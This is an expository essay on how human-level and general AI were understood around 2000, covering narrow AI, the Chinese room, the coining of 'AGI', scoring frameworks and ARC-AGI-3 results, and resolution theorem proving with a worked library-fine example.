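# Human-level AI as seen in the early 2000s: how it differed from narrow AI, what reasoning it needed and how much computing power

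## AI around the year 2000 and the words used for it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people. By 2000 it had produced many working programs, each useful for one kind of task, but not the machine its founders set out to build in the 1950s, one with the general intelligence of a person. Such a machine, called human-level AI, would be about as able as a person across the whole range of human intellectual work. Few people in the field expected it soon, and they disagreed about why. Some thought it required much faster computers, while others thought computers were already fast enough but nobody knew how to program them.

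### What the programs could do

Chess was AI's showpiece. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, and by 2000 anyone could buy a machine of master strength for a few hundred dollars. *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2000) explained to lay readers that such machines played well mainly by brute force. They looked at hundreds of thousands of positions, and beating a world champion took about 200 million a second. McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, was unimpressed. He argued that when a computer needs vast amounts of calculation to match a person, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently. Go supported his argument. A Go player splits the board into smaller battles, analyses each and then works out how they affect one another. Nobody had managed to program that well, and despite considerable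 effort, Go programs were very bad players.

Expert systems had a longer commercial record. A "knowledge engineer" builds one by interviewing specialists and writing what they know into a program, usually as rules. XCON automatically configured hardware for the computer maker DEC and saved the company millions of dollars a year, according to *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003). Programs that read electrocardiograms were good enough that people routinely paid for them.

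MYCIN, from 1974, shows the limits best. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and suggested treatments better than medical students or practising doctors did, as long as its users kept to its intended purpose. McCarthy pointed out that the program had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events happening in time. The specialists who supplied its medical knowledge understood all of these, but the knowledge engineers recorded what they heard in a framework that couldn't represent them. A system like this is useful only because its user supplies the common sense.

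Many other AI programs did more modest work. Some advised on whether to accept a credit-card purchase, a task that suits a computer because the answer is one of a few fixed categories and the evidence comes in a known form: the cardholder's payment record, the item, the shop and any earlier frauds there. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) mentions reading machines for the blind, which depend on recognising printed characters, and software that rearranged factory schedules as supply and demand changed. United Airlines had replaced the keypad menu on its flight-information line with a system that recognised spoken flight numbers and city names. McCarthy found it convenient, though he noted that most people who tried giving their own computers spoken orders had gone back to the keyboard and mouse. Microsoft's Office Assistant, the cartoon figure that popped up in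 Word, used a Bayesian network (a map of how likely various causes are, given the evidence) to guess when a user needed help, but the American Heritage writer knew of nobody who didn't want it to go away.

In 1995 a vision system from Carnegie Mellon University steered a van for all but 52 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the brake and accelerator. In 1999 a NASA computer program ran a spacecraft for over a day without ground control. Menzies, who collected these cases, meant it as praise when he described AI as routine.

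### Why few people promised more

AI researchers had made large promises before. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved "within a generation", and Herbert Simon, another pioneer, expected machines to do any work a man can do by 1985. But in the 1970s, American Heritage recounts, nobody could get a computer to understand a simple children's story as well as a four-year-old does. Researchers narrowed their goals to vision, responsive robots, or expertise in one field. The Lighthill Report led the British government to stop supporting AI research at nearly every university. By 1982 Minsky admitted that the problem was among the hardest science had ever taken on. Expert systems nevertheless brought a boom. Attendance at the main American AI conference soared until the mid-1980s, start-ups multiplied, and expectations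 again far exceeded what the programs could do. Americans remember the bust that followed as the "AI Winter".

After two such rounds, researchers had good reason to keep quiet about human-level AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it might well arrive within fifty years, but he began *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000) by conceding that the history of the field was "littered with broken promises". Pennachin and Goertzel, who did work on general intelligence, complained in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* that it had a bad reputation, as if they were trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Researchers also had a more respectable reason for silence. According to McCarthy, most of them believed that human-level AI needed fundamental new ideas, and nobody could predict when those would come.

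### Reasoning and computing speed

People writing about AI around 2000 often suspected that machines fell short of human intelligence because they lacked some of the kinds of reasoning people use, and because they were too slow. Explaining these ideas requires a few definitions.

In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If the library is closed on Mondays and today is Monday, then the library is closed today. New information can't overturn that conclusion unless one of the premises was false. The drawback is that a deductive conclusion never goes beyond what the premises already contain.

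Induction means inferring a general rule or a prediction from particular cases. For example, if the bus has come late every morning this month, it is sensible to conclude that it will be late tomorrow. Induction can lead to new conclusions like this one, but they aren't guaranteed to be true, since the company may have changed the timetable overnight. A program that learns from past frauds what a suspicious purchase looks like works by induction, while an expert system that applies stored rules to a fresh case works largely by deduction.

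The usual unit of computer speed was the MIPS, one million instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary processor step, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so 1 MIPS is about 10^6 operations per second. The conversion is rough because one processor's instruction may do more than another's. Bostrom put a high-end personal computer of 2000 at about 1,000 MIPS, or 10^9 operations per second, and the most powerful supercomputer at about 10 million MIPS, or 10^13 operations per second.

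The question of how much computing an intelligent machine needs has two parts. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to operate the finished system. If a program had to perform 10^13 operations for each second of conversation, the supercomputer could just keep up, but the personal computer would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each of those seconds. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning, rather than a rate. A program that learned from examples for 30 days on the personal computer would have used about 2.6 × 10^15 operations. The supercomputer could perform the same number in a little over four minutes.

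Most of the estimates people argued over around 2000 were of the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. Bostrom compared computers with the processing speed of the brain. He also expected a machine modelled on the brain to start out like a toddler and need teaching, but he did not estimate how many operations the teaching would take.

### Strong, weak, applied, narrow, general

The vocabulary for the ambitious kind of AI was a muddle, largely because "strong AI" had two meanings.

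The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets psychologists formulate and test their hypotheses more exactly. Strong AI is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle had no objection to weak AI. He illustrated the strong claim with a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about restaurant stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, even though the story doesn't include this detail, and the program could do the same.

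Searle used a thought experiment, which became famous as the Chinese room, to dispute the claim that such a program understands the story. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching some shapes with others and handing shapes back. He does not know that one batch is a story, another is a list of questions, and the shapes he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that outsiders cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing of the story either.

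Some critics replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does understand. Searle then has the man memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still knows no Chinese. Critics could answer that he now houses a second system, which understands Chinese while he does not. Searle thought this assumed what was in dispute, that the right inputs, outputs and program are enough for understanding. Neither side seems able to persuade the other from there.

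Searle's argument, though, starts by accepting that the machine performs well, which makes the word "strong" confusing. Even if a computer could do all the intellectual work of a person, strong AI in Searle's sense might still be false. Conversely, the people Searle was arguing with made the strong claim for a program that dealt with restaurants.

Engineers and futurists gave "strong AI" a new meaning, a machine with the abilities of a person. In a May 2000 introduction to the field, the philosopher Jack Copeland divided AI research into three kinds according to its aims. Strong AI tries to build a machine whose overall intellectual ability is indistinguishable from a human being's. Applied AI tries to make commercially useful "smart" systems, and it includes most of the AI programs in daily use in 2000. Cognitive simulation uses programs to test theories of how the human mind works, which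 is close to what Searle had meant by weak AI. "Weak AI" also took on other meanings. Some philosophers used it for the claim that machines could act as if they were intelligent, and in ordinary talk it could sound as if the programs themselves were weak.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had pioneered character recognition and wrote popular forecasts of machine intelligence, instead contrasted strong AI with "narrow AI". Goertzel (2007) believes he got the term "narrow AI" from one of Kurzweil's books but does not name the book. A narrow AI program performs well in one specialised area but cannot transfer its ability to another; Goertzel's usual example is Deep Blue. The term overlaps with Copeland's applied AI but also covers a chess program written purely out of curiosity, with no customer. By 2002 the contrast had reached the business press. According to the Foresight Institute's *Red Herring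 slams hype in AI claims*, the magazine Red Herring conceded that narrow applications had made some progress but saw virtually none toward "generalized AI", and Kurzweil wrote a reply.

The opposite of narrow AI came to be called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term people coined twice. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on arms races for a nanotechnology conference in November 1997. He feared that fully automated arms production would make any confrontation between equal powers unstable, and he wanted a term for AI that could replace people throughout such a system. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.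 They did not have to be conscious or built like a brain, as long as they could do jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle.

Ben Goertzel had not heard of this paper when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on the subject in about 2002. Their provisional title was "Real AI". Goertzel (2011) recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this was too controversial, so he asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" was already Searle's term. It also implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed insulting to their makers and untrue of Deep Blue's chess. The new name also had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests aim to measure. Goertzel remembers the book as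 appearing in 2005, but its publisher, Springer, gives the copyright year as 2007 and dates the first hardcover to the end of November 2006.

In the book's opening chapter, Pennachin and Goertzel describe AGI as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud's definition did not require such an inner life. Under both definitions, general AI is a system that can learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. This differs slightly from human-level AI, because a machine could attempt any task and still do all of them worse than a ten-year-old.

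Goertzel himself thought "general" a problematic word, since every real intelligence is better at some kinds of problem than at others. In 2007 he placed AGI somewhere between Deep Blue and the purely theoretical systems of the computer scientists Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a definition he called "kind of fuzzy". Those theoretical systems are completely general but would need more computing power than the physical universe holds. Fortune (2026) was still reporting new attempts to measure where a given machine falls within this range.

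## What was thought to make intelligence general

In the early 2000s, people working on general AI tried to define it more exactly than as "able to solve problems across many domains." That description is fair, but it isn't much help in building a general AI, because it doesn't specify how many domains are enough or whether the machine must be good at a new task from the start or only able to become good at it.

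Pennachin and Goertzel started from the psychology of human intelligence, which they considered "not all that general". Most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract, but they do much better when the same question concerns a familiar social situation. Evolution gave people efficient special circuitry for vision, language, movement and dealing with one another. They can still solve problems outside those areas, but often only by slow and cumbersome means such as mathematics. A machine with roughly human-like intelligence would therefore need both general and special abilities. Pennachin and Goertzel listed five things it should be able to do:

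- solve problems without restriction to a domain, in the sense that a person can;
- solve problems in some particular domains especially efficiently;
- use its general and its specialised abilities together;
- learn from its environment, from teachers and from other intelligent systems;
- become better at new types of problem as it gains experience with them.

They were least sure that general intelligence required special efficiency in particular areas, since a machine might be so good at general problem-solving that it needed no specialities. But they guessed that any machine with limited resources would have to specialise somewhat, as people do.

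In *Essentials of general intelligence*, written for the same book, Peter Voss (2002) defined general intelligence more briefly as the ability, in principle, to learn anything. This definition depends on a system's ability to acquire knowledge and skills, not on how many it already has. Voss also thought the system should learn autonomously, exploring and experimenting in pursuit of goals that may change, and should fit new knowledge into what it has already learned. Generality in this sense is a matter of degree, increasing from hard-wired responses to an animal such as a dog, and then to a person.

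### A chess program and a card game

Suppose the owner of a chess program in 2000 wants it to learn a simple card game. Two players get 13 cards each from a pack of 52, the rest stay face down, and the players compete for tricks.

A chess program has a record of the board, a routine that lists the legal moves, a formula that scores positions, and a search that tries out moves and replies. None of these parts can be used to play a card game. The record consists of 64 squares, each empty or occupied by a chess piece, so it can't represent a hand of cards. Its owner can't explain the rules to the program either, because it only accepts chess moves as input. The list of legal moves and the scoring formula also apply only to chess. Looking ahead helps in cards too, but the chess search relies on seeing the whole position. In the card game, the opponent holds 13 of the 39 cards that are out of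 sight, which allows about 8.1 billion different hands, and the search can't handle more than one possibility.

So the program has only one of the five abilities, special efficiency in a domain. It can't solve problems outside chess. A chess player who takes up cards can still use the habit of asking what the opponent will do next, but the program has no general ability to combine with its chess search. It couldn't learn a card game from a teacher, even over a thousand hands, and that experience wouldn't make it any better at a second card game.

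A programmer could rewrite the program to play cards, but then the programmer would be the one who had learned the game. Voss made the same point about people who select and format a program's data, writing that the extra intelligence "resides in the human, not the software". In the slides for a talk on human-level AI, McCarthy (2004) similarly required that the machine be able to take account of new information without a person redesigning it.

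Voss's definition rates the chess program lower than the list of five does, because it gives no credit for playing chess well. The two standards differ more on a program that contains a thousand card games, each coded by hand. Someone using the list might say this program had made a start toward general intelligence, since it could handle a fairly wide range of problems. By Voss's definition it would have made no progress, because it could not learn another game.

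### Would narrow programs broaden?

In a September 2002 essay, Kurzweil wrote that narrow systems were already broadening and that this trend would culminate in strong AI, a machine with human-level abilities. If he was right, the speech recogniser on an airline's phone line and a bank's fraud detector were early stages of the general machine, and the way to reach it was to keep improving products that people already paid for.

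Pennachin and Goertzel thought this kind of assumption was only partly true. They argued that the best way to build one faculty in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside a whole mind. The airline's system illustrates this, though the example isn't theirs. It only has to pick out flight numbers and city names, so it can do well by matching sounds against a fixed list. A general machine listening to a stranger has no such list. It would have to work out a mumbled word partly from what the speaker was likely to mean, which could draw on anything it knew, and better list-matching would do little to help it do that.

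The Novamente project tried to combine ideas from several schools of AI. Its developers found that they could not simply plug together modules from different schools and had to reinvent most of the ideas.

Voss conceded that work on specific domains could eventually converge with work on general intelligence, but he expected the route to be long and inefficient. He argued that a general system can learn any speciality, as people can, but that having one speciality doesn't enable a system to learn others.

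McCarthy wrote that all the early workers in AI had aimed at human level, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited goals only began in the 1970s. He doubted that much of this research, aimed at short-term payoff, was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it was. That is fair to the builders of expert systems, but Kurzweil did claim that such research was on a path to human-level AI.

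On the evidence available in 2002, the critics had the stronger argument. AI had spread into more and more applications, but that did not show that any single program had become broader. Kurzweil needed an example of a program that had taken on a second domain without a programmer rebuilding it. Pennachin and Goertzel could point to programs that were good at chess or at verifying theorems in particular sorts of logic, but no program was good at logical and mathematical reasoning in general.

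### Was generality worth the cost?

Another possibility was that general AI was feasible but not worth the cost. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in *Is Software Generality Overrated?* (1997), which he posted to the Extropians, a mailing list for technological optimists, three days after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. He had no doubt that software would one day be as general as people, but he wondered how long the costs and benefits would delay it.

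Hanson thought the benefits of general software were smaller than they looked, because people already have more generality than they can use. Many spend all day on one narrow task and long to express their other sides, and Hanson said that people like him leave promising careers out of boredom. He also saw clear drawbacks. Software that does many different things runs more slowly and takes longer to write, test and maintain. It would also need the huge stock of common sense that people draw on, which would be daunting to write down. Hanson therefore expected people to keep the general work and give computers the routine, specific parts. This division might shift slowly, since people would also be getting better at general tasks, partly by learning to use computers. If they eventually learned to speed up and modify their own brains, AI might never displace them.

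Voss agreed that generality had a "hefty efficiency price". He wrote that Deep Blue would not have become champion if its designers had also wanted it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose diseases. But he still favored building a general system, because engineering a separate one for every application is also expensive, and a system that learned its skills would let developers solve the hard problems once.

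The strength of Hanson's argument therefore depended on how a machine would become broad. His argument is strong if a programmer has to write each new skill, because every added task then takes more work. If the machine learns its skills, most of the work comes at the beginning. Hanson was describing existing software in 1997, while Voss had only a prototype in 2002.

### Breadth from broad data

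Breadth came from training single models on very broad data, which neither Kurzweil nor his critics had described, and not from extending chess programs or expert systems. The models are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts these strengths, called weights, until the network produces useful output. Developers trained language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on text from the internet, so each model's weights hold information on subjects as different as chess openings, the rules of rummy and contract law. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, took it for granted that these models hold far more knowledge than any person.

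More recently, the leading labs have added extensive practice to training. According to Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), they are betting that a model trained on millions of tasks with checkable results, across thousands of simulated environments, will acquire general problem-solving skills. This partly supports Kurzweil's view, since many of those tasks are narrow, but having one model learn them all is different from separate products growing broader.

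This also changed Hanson's calculation. Training is a one-time cost, which Patel describes as spread over billions of user sessions, and a user who wants a new task done often only has to describe it. Training is still enormously expensive, and Patel reckons that during it the models are about a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples. Models have also gained breadth unevenly, learning to write code faster than to operate ordinary software and websites. Patel thinks one reason is that a developer can set a thousand copies of a model to work on the same programming problem, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand copies trying to go through its checkout.

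Voss wanted to begin with the learning ability of an animal or a young child and called language, at that stage, a "costly sideshow". He also thought that much of the effort spent on accumulating huge amounts of knowledge would be wasted. Development went in almost the opposite order, and the first broad systems worked in language and had huge amounts of knowledge, though they learned it from text rather than from hand-written rules.

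According to Proulx (2007), Goertzel replied to Kurzweil that year by suggesting that talking parrots be put into the online world Second Life, where they would learn language from thousands of human users. They would learn through live conversation rather than from what people had already written. He and Pennachin had written that, in ten years' time, AGI might have arrived by methods "totally unrelated to those described here".

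### Putting a number on generality

Deep Blue only played chess, so it was clearly not general. But GPT-5 could write essays, solve equations and describe photographs, and people could reasonably disagree about how general it was. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to settle this with a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They identify the abilities this requires using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from over a century of test results by looking for abilities that tend to correlate.

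From this theory they take ten broad abilities and give each a maximum of 10 points. A score of 100 counts as AGI.

| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
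| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, other people's beliefs, planning, adaptation | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
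| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Deep Blue would presumably have scored zero, because none of these tests is a chess game. GPT-5 scored above zero on nine of the ten abilities, which makes it different in kind from the programs of 2000, but its scores were very uneven.

In reasoning, GPT-5 scored 2 out of 2 for deduction but only 2 out of 4 for induction. Khoja and Hiscott, one of whom helped to write the definition, suspect that much of the shortfall comes from poor visual perception. On a well-known IQ test made of visual patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the puzzles as text descriptions, which put them above most people. GPT-5 also scored zero for adaptation, which requires inferring an unstated rule from feedback alone. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the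 example given, is a very simple game in which a person sorts cards and hears only "right" or "wrong".

The zero for long-term memory storage is more serious. GPT-5's weights did not change after training, so it learned nothing lasting from its users. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and putting everything it might need there. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a workaround a "capability contortion". It is expensive, and they argue that it fails when a job requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

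### Objections to the score

Much of the criticism concerns how the ten scores are combined into one. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed earns it 9 points towards AGI, even though it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this, conceding that a system with a total of 90 and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, that other weights could be reasonable, and that it is better to report the whole profile than the total.

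Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, the formula is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. A system with only two abilities, at 90% and 10%, has an ordinary average of 50%. Its geometric average, which the formula approaches as p goes to 0, is 30%, and its harmonic average, at p = −1, is 18%. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (he works from a total one point higher than the one in the table) to 24%.

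It seems right that a strength in mathematics shouldn't cancel out a missing memory, but the figure of 24% is less reliable than it looks. The calculation fails if a score is exactly zero, so Fourati substitutes a floor of one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric average of 16%. A floor of 1% would be just as defensible for an ability too weak to measure, and it would raise the average to about 39%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test on which versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. That is weak support, because there is no reason to treat a percentage of puzzles solved as comparable with a percentage of general intelligence.

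The score also depends on choices made before averaging. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that graders still have to decide how to adapt the human tests to machines and under what memory conditions to run them. The definition also doesn't state whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude movement and touch from the definition because they want to measure the mind, not the sensors and motors attached to it.

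A deeper worry is that human tests may reveal less about machines than about people. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others, so a few puzzles can reveal a lot about a person. A machine's abilities may not be correlated in this way, so it may solve the puzzles in the test and then fail at something a person would find almost identical. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks rather than a fixed set of questions and advising graders to rephrase questions that a model may have seen in training. These measures make cheating harder, but they can't guarantee that a pass means the same for a machine as for a person.

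By Voss's standard, the total score used by Hendrycks and colleagues gives most of its points for the wrong things. The parts closest to Voss's criterion, the ability to learn anything, are memory storage and adaptation. Together they are worth 11 points out of 100, and GPT-5 got none of them. The published scores are also out of date, since in August 2026 the official page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although much stronger models had come out.

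### Learning an unfamiliar game

A newer test is much closer to what Voss had in mind. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, counts a machine as AGI if it can learn every skill that people can learn, and learn it just as efficiently. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the foundation's test, which consists of small abstract games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a way to win. Voss had proposed something similar in 2002, a two-dimensional virtual world in which a program would explore a maze and discover which objects helped or hindered it.

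The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games and used the median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. The leading models scored poorly at first. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* gives 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's earlier reasoning between steps. With the adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

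Many news reports compared the 99.9% with the earlier model's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the two models had not taken the same test, and that the fair comparison was 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still a very large jump. The researchers quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also saw the adapter as a reason to discount the higher score. But the adapter lets the model keep its train of thought, as the human players could, without giving it any information about the games.

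ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around, then added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. The owner of the chess program needed a programmer to do this kind of work.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said outright that it had. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test of general intelligence is generally accepted. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

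Astra's results make it hard to deny that a machine can now learn new kinds of task, at least within one session, but it still has difficulty keeping what it has learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that when developers adjust a network's weights to teach it something new, the change tends to overwrite what it learned before. They therefore train it in large batches before release, and a user's praise or correction does not change the weights. Voss had already complained in 2002 that many AI systems did all their learning in batches and could not add to it afterwards.

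Opinions differ on how much this matters. Patel describes the optimists' argument that a model might not need to change its weights at all if its context window could hold six months of work experience. Patel himself expects learning on the job to be the next big breakthrough, one that had not yet happened in 2026. Someone who taught a model the card game on Monday would have to explain it again on Tuesday, unless the software around the model had kept notes for it to reread.

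## Deductive reasoning by machine

A program that reasons by deduction is given its rules and only has to work out what follows from them. This was one of the first things AI programs could do. In 1956, at the Dartmouth College conference where the field got its name, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented Logic Theorist, a program that proved elementary theorems of logic. Nearly everyone who heard of it thought it remarkable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*.

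The program relied on the work of Gottlob Frege and other nineteenth-century logicians, who showed that a mathematical proof can be written as a series of small steps, each of which produces a new sentence from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Applying the rule doesn't require understanding the sentences, so a machine can do it. Many programs used first-order logic, which can express statements about particular things and about all or some things of a kind. McCarthy pointed out that mathematical logic covers all reasoning whose conclusions are certain to be correct, whatever the subject. He did not think it covered all good reasoning, since people often reach sensible conclusions that they later have to withdraw.

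### A proof worked by hand

Suppose a library fines anyone who returns a book late and anyone who returns a damaged book, and does not lend to people who owe a fine. Ana has just returned a book. The librarian remembers that it was late or damaged, but not which. May Ana borrow another?

A program can answer this by resolution, a rule of inference that the logician John Alan Robinson published in 1965. Somebody first has to write the facts and rules as "or" sentences. "If X returned a book late, X owes a fine" becomes "X did not return a book late, or X owes a fine", which is true in exactly the same cases. The program then has four sentences:

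- X did not return a book late, or X owes a fine.
- X did not return a damaged book, or X owes a fine.
- X does not owe a fine, or X may not borrow.
- Ana returned a book late, or Ana returned a damaged book.

Resolution combines two sentences when one contains a statement that the other denies. It drops the statement and its denial, then joins what is left with "or". From "A or B" and "not A, or C" it derives "B or C". This is valid because C must be true if A is true, and B must be true if A is false. If a sentence applies to any X, the program may replace X with a name.

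Programs that use resolution generally work by contradiction. This one adds "Ana may borrow", the opposite of what it has to prove, and looks for a contradiction.

| The program combines | with | and derives |
|---|---|---|
| Ana may borrow | X does not owe a fine, or X may not borrow | Ana does not owe a fine |
| Ana does not owe a fine | X did not return a book late, or X owes a fine | Ana did not return a book late |
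| Ana does not owe a fine | X did not return a damaged book, or X owes a fine | Ana did not return a damaged book |
| Ana did not return a book late | Ana returned a book late, or Ana returned a damaged book | Ana returned a damaged book |
| Ana returned a damaged book | Ana did not return a damaged book | a contradiction |

So Ana may not borrow, and the program has established this without ever settling whether the book was late or damaged.

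Robinson proved that this one rule, plus a step that merges repeated statements, is enough for all of first-order logic. Whenever a conclusion follows from its premises, some chain of resolution steps ends in a contradiction. The difficulty is finding that chain, since even in this tiny example the program has five possible first steps. For instance, it could combine the rule about late books with the fact about Ana and derive that Ana owes a fine or returned a damaged book. That inference is valid, but the proof above doesn't use it.

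### Why a general method gave narrow programs

Resolution works as well for geometry or medicine as for library fines. Yet Pennachin and Goertzel, with good reason, listed theorem proving and medical diagnosis alongside chess as examples of narrow AI.

The main limitation is that people chose the premises. In Ana's case, somebody decided that lateness, damage and fines mattered and left out the opening hours and Ana's age. People also chose the premises for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed blood infections. Its makers at Stanford later removed the medical rules and offered the rest as EMYCIN, or "empty MYCIN", which other people used to build expert systems on other subjects. The reasoning part was general, but people had to write a new set of rules for each subject. The Cyc project tried to solve this by having people write down all of common sense in logical form.

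People also tuned the search to the subject. In 1996 EQP, a prover written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, settled the Robbins conjecture after about eight days of computing. The conjecture, a question in algebra, had been open since the 1930s. This was a real discovery by a machine, but McCune had designed EQP for reasoning about equations and had supplied the axioms and the question.

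The General Problem Solver, an early program, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle them. Pennachin and Goertzel thought a mind would probably need something like this, but they noted that the program did not learn and that its rigidity limited what it could solve. One of its successes was a type of puzzle in which letters stand for digits, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Ten letters can stand for ten digits in 3,628,800 ways. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O, so E must be 0 or 9. Noticing this rules out four-fifths of the possibilities, but the trick is useful only for sums with letters.

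McCarthy wanted a "general theory of special tricks". He wanted programs to search no more than people do, and he and Tom Costello had come close on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a frame. His test case for creative solutions was the mutilated checkerboard. The problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corner squares are cut from a chessboard. A program that tries out arrangements faces a huge search. But the covering is impossible because every domino covers one square of each colour, and opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Programmers could put the colours into the problem themselves, but then they would have supplied the creative part.

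### The cost of searching without a trick

Suppose a prover has 20 possible steps at each point and the shortest proof takes 15 steps. There are then 20^15, or about 3 × 10^19, possible chains of that length. Even if a computer could check a whole chain in one operation, the fastest supercomputer of 2000 would need about 38 days to check them all, and a high-end personal computer would need about a thousand years. If the proof took 20 steps, the supercomputer would need more than 300,000 years.

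Faster machines help little because each additional step multiplies the work by 20. A computer 10,000 times faster gains only about three steps (20^3 is 8,000). If computer speed doubles every one to two years, a prover's users wait roughly four to nine years for each extra step. McCarthy expected that another factor of 1,000 in speed would not bring human-level AI, and in this example it would add a little over two steps.

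The count is too high for real provers, because many of the chains contain the same steps in a different order and a well-designed program stores what it has already derived. Avoiding this repetition can save a lot of work, but the work still tends to multiply as proofs get longer.

For a general machine the problem was worse, because knowledge adds possible steps. A prover that has only the library's rules has few wrong steps to try. If it also had facts about dogs, tax law and the boiling point of water, it might have 1,000 possible steps at each point, and there would be 10^45 chains of fifteen steps. Expert systems were fast partly because they contained so little knowledge. People who hoped for general deduction therefore had reason to want enormous computers, and Japan tried to build some. Its Fifth Generation project, begun in 1982, developed parallel machines for logical inference.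 Pennachin and Goertzel thought the project was doomed because it took a pure engineering approach, with no underlying theory of the mind.

### What no computer can do, and what may only be slow

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether it is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. A systematic prover will eventually find a proof if one exists. If none exists, it may run forever, and the user has no general way to tell whether to keep waiting. Faster computers don't remove this limit. But it doesn't prevent a program from proving any particular theorem, and nobody has shown that people can do better.

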